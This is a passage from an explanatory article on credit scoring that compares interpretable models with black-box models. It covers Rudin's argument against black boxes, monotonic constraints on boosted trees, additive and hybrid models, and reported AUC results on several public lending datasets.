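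Some public datasets also contain columns recorded after the outcome, such as the amount recovered from a defaulter. A model that uses them gets an AUC that no lender could achieve when deciding on an application. A published gap between logistic regression and boosted trees on such a dataset, whichever model scores higher, does not indicate what a bank would gain.

### Should lenders refuse a better black box?

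Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations seldom have to choose between accuracy and readability, and calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is either secret or too complicated for people to understand. When the inputs are structured and meaningful, she writes, simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally after preprocessing.

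In her own example, a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained much more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it. Give Me Some Credit also supports her argument, since better-prepared inputs were nearly enough to match the neural network. The Taiwan data fits her argument less well, at least if the readable model has to be a logistic regression.

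Rudin also objects to explaining a black box with a second model. A second model that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten. It may also rely on inputs that the original never uses. This objection is strong against a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, but weaker against Shapley attribution, which runs the lender's own model. Shapley attribution leaves a lot out, but an adverse action notice only has to give the principal reasons.

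Models with many hand-entered inputs are also more prone to clerical errors. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict rearrest, requires more than 130 factors. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 10% if there were only ten factors. A logistic regression with 130 hand-entered inputs would have the same problem, so this is a reason to prefer models with fewer inputs, whatever their type.

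Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. She suggests this rule might exclude some commercial credit scores. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version that puts the burden of proof on the deployer, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. Rudin's weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She accepts that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing to build, but thinks a flawed decision costs more.

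The strict rule does not cover cases where the black box is better, and which cases those are depends on what counts as performing "as well". The 0.3-point gap on LendingClub is probably small enough to count, but the 5.6-point gap on the Taiwan data probably is not. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a bank barred from using a much better model will manage its risks less well. Schwartz and colleagues cite research by Alonso and Carbó in which machine learning could reduce a bank's required capital by 12.4% to 17%. The bank would save money, but the public would benefit only if the lower risk estimates proved right.

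A less accurate model can also hurt borrowers. If two models approve the same number of people, the one that ranks applicants less well around the cutoff refuses more people who would have repaid and accepts more who will default. The AUC alone can't show how many, because it averages over every possible cutoff.

The loss of accuracy may mainly affect people with little credit history. Kanziga and colleagues used a survey from four East African countries to predict who had a bank account, not who would default. For people with little schooling, no mobile phone or no formal job, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.782 and XGBoost 0.856, a gap of 7.4 points compared with 1.9 for everyone. Both figures for this group are imprecise because its test data included only about 37 account holders.

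Rudin's weaker proposal addresses much of this, because a lender that reports the accuracy of both its black box and an interpretable model lets others judge whether the difference justifies using the black box. She also defines interpretability broadly, as a spectrum that includes models with only light constraints, so the alternatives to a black box extend well beyond plain logistic regression.

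### Constraining boosted trees

A monotonic constraint is the smallest change to a boosted model. XGBoost and LightGBM enforce it as they grow each tree, by rejecting any split that would move the prediction in the forbidden direction and limiting the values of later leaves so that further splits can't reverse the order. CatBoost instead adjusts the leaf values after each round. If no tree's output can fall as missed payments increase, the sum of the trees' outputs can't fall either.

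Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, fitted models with each of the three packages on five public datasets, with and without monotonicity constraints. He calculated the percentage fall in AUC and the change in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. He also fitted XGBoost with every constraint reversed.

| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score | Fall in AUC, directions reversed |
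|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

A fall of 0.2% would reduce an AUC of 0.80 to 0.798, so a large consumer lender can probably constrain its main inputs without losing much accuracy. The loss was larger in the Polish data, where Koklev constrained nearly two thirds of the inputs and trained the model on few companies. The predicted probabilities worsened much more than the ranking, so a bank that uses its predictions to set prices or capital should check both. The German figures are uncertain because the test set had only 300 cases.

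The last column addresses the concern, raised in an earlier section, that a constraint can hide a wrong sign that would have alerted a reviewer. If the developer has chosen a direction that contradicts the data, accuracy will usually fall noticeably, so a validator can check by fitting the model with and without the constraint. This won't catch every mistake, since an input that hardly matters can be constrained in the wrong direction with almost no loss of accuracy.

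Monotonic constraints make a boosted model's behaviour more predictable without making the model readable. A reviewer knows that another missed payment can't lower the predicted risk, but still needs software to calculate any increase.

### Curves, rules and short lists of inputs

An additive model goes further by giving up most or all interactions. It replaces each straight-line term of a logistic regression with a curve:

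log-odds = constant + *f*₁(missed payments) + *f*₂(utilisation) + *f*₃(file age)

Each curve here is the whole effect of its input, whereas the explanation software for boosted trees can leave a reader unsure where an effect comes from. The curve for utilisation could be flat up to 50% and rise after that, which the single coefficient of 0.02 cannot represent. An applicant's reasons are also easy to calculate. The contribution of utilisation is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height in the reference group, regardless of the order in which the lender considers the inputs.

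The explainable boosting machine fits these curves with boosted trees. It grows a small tree on the first input alone, updates the errors, and does the same for each remaining input. It then cycles through the inputs again, sometimes for thousands of rounds. Because each tree uses only one input, the software can add up all the trees for utilisation and store the result as one curve. Developers can also allow terms for pairs of inputs, as Caruana and colleagues did in their pneumonia model.

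On the later LendingClub loans, Schwartz and colleagues' explainable boosting machine reached an AUC of 0.674, slightly ahead of both XGBoost and logistic regression. Adding interactions between up to nine pairs of inputs improved the researchers' accuracy measures by at most 0.4%. One interaction also implied that people with high incomes and small loans were riskier than people with low incomes and large ones, which a credit officer would struggle to defend. A lender could therefore leave out the interactions on these data, but the Taiwan results suggest that this would not always be safe.

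Curves can still be a lot to review. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) counts more than 12,000 conditions that someone would have to read to audit a whole explainable boosting machine with 30 inputs. The count overstates the work, since a reviewer can look at 30 graphs instead of reading every step in them. But small irregularities in a curve are easy to overlook.

Another approach, penalised logistic tree regression, adds inputs found by decision trees to a logistic regression. A tree with one split supplies a yes-or-no input, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment, and a tree with two splits supplies a combination, such as no missed payments and utilisation above 60%. A version of the lasso then selects which terms to keep. Each remaining term has an ordinary coefficient, which shows how much it adds to the log-odds.

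LendingClub's 87 inputs form 3,741 candidate pairs, which makes it difficult to choose among them. Many of the pairs describe nearly the same borrowers, and a lasso can choose arbitrarily among overlapping inputs, as an earlier section showed. In Schwartz and colleagues' tests, this method predicted less accurately than XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine.

Krishnamoorthy reduces the overlap by allowing each original input to appear in only one tree. He then discards the leaf values and fits one lasso-penalized logistic regression to indicators of which leaf each case falls in. On twelve medical datasets, the method was competitive with tuned ensembles and gave reviewers 9 to 87 times fewer conditions to read than XGBoost did. He did not test it on credit data, where the important inputs may well belong in more than one combination.

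A lender can also use fewer inputs. Schwartz and colleagues' ten-input models, described earlier, were about as accurate as their full XGBoost model. The ten most important inputs were largely the same for logistic regression, XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine, so the choice looks less arbitrary than if it came from one model's ranking. When Schwartz and colleagues also removed lower-ranked inputs that closely duplicated others, the AUC of their 20-input models rose by less than 0.2 points. A short list makes every kind of model easier to check. But if one of the ten inputs is a FICO score, part of the explanation is inside a score that the lender did not build.

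### A logistic core with a flexible correction

Hybrid models use a more flexible model to correct a logistic regression. Kanziga and colleagues fit a scorecard, train XGBoost to predict the scorecard's errors, and add a fraction of the predicted error to the scorecard's probability. The fraction is larger for predictions near 50%, where the scorecard is less certain. On the Taiwan data, the hybrid's AUC was 0.776, practically the same as that of XGBoost alone.

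The researchers measure how far the scorecard explains each prediction by dividing the scorecard's probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction. They call a prediction fully interpretable if this ratio is at least 0.9, and "ML-driven" if it is below 0.7. Only 6% of the Taiwan predictions were fully interpretable, and 65% were ML-driven.

As Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge, the measure rates predictions for high-risk applicants as more interpretable by construction. If a correction lowered the refused applicant's risk from 33% to 23%, the ratio would be 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10), or 0.77. If a correction raised the average applicant's risk from 6.7% to 10.7%, the ratio would be 0.63, and the prediction would count as ML-driven even though the correction was 4 percentage points rather than 10. It is therefore unsurprising that the fully interpretable group had the highest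 default rate.

The corrections can also affect some groups more than others. In the East African survey, 68% of people with at most primary education received ML-driven predictions, compared with 36% of those with more schooling. If a lender's data showed the same pattern, the coefficients would explain a smaller share of decisions about less educated applicants than about others.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues add the correction to the log-odds instead:

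log-odds = (constant + coefficients × inputs) + neural network correction

Without a further restriction, the network could fit some of the linear effects that the coefficients should describe, and the split between them would be arbitrary. The method therefore removes from the network's internal outputs everything that a linear combination of the inputs could reproduce, so the network can contribute only curves and interactions. The removal also makes the variation in the two parts add up to the variation in the total, so a reviewer can calculate what share comes from the coefficients.

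| Dataset | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, hybrid | Share of log-odds variation from coefficients | Decisions the correction changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 0.589 | 0.597 | 98% | 0.5% |
| South German | 0.818 | 0.823 | 96% | 3.0% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 0.582 | 0.587 | 95% | 2.8% |
| MyHome | 0.615 | 0.616 | 94% | 2.2% |
| Vehicle Loan | 0.631 | 0.641 | 81% | 0.4% |
| UK Credit | 0.712 | 0.722 | 75% | 0.0% |
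| Taiwan | 0.722 | 0.774 | 53% | 8.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.850 | 40% | 3.4% |

In the first four rows, the coefficients account for nearly all the variation in the log-odds, and in most of them the correction adds at most about half a point of accuracy. A lender could drop the correction and keep an ordinary logistic regression. In the last two rows, the hybrid is much more accurate, but about half or more of the variation comes from the network, so the coefficients alone give an incomplete account of the model.

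The last column understates the problem for lenders because it counts a decision as changed only if the correction moves the predicted risk across 50%. Only 4% of borrowers in the UK data default, so probably almost nobody has a predicted risk near 50%, with or without the correction. If a lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above 11%, many more of its decisions could depend on the network.

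Medina-Olivares and colleagues also checked the coefficients' signs. They moved each input in the direction that should raise risk according to its coefficient, and recorded how often the full model's predicted risk fell instead. For the worst input in the Taiwan data, it fell for 47% of people, so the coefficient's sign was little better than chance as a guide to an individual prediction. In the UK data the worst figure was 43%, even though the coefficients account for 75% of the variation. A compliance officer who took reasons for refusal from the coefficients alone could tell some applicants that an input had counted against them when it had helped.

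The lender therefore also has to explain the correction, which requires the same tools and testing as explaining a boosted model. It may be able to shrink the correction first by replacing the linear core with an additive model, an option Medina-Olivares and colleagues note. On Give Me Some Credit, dividing the inputs into ranges was nearly enough to match the neural network, so an additive core's curves would probably make the correction much smaller.
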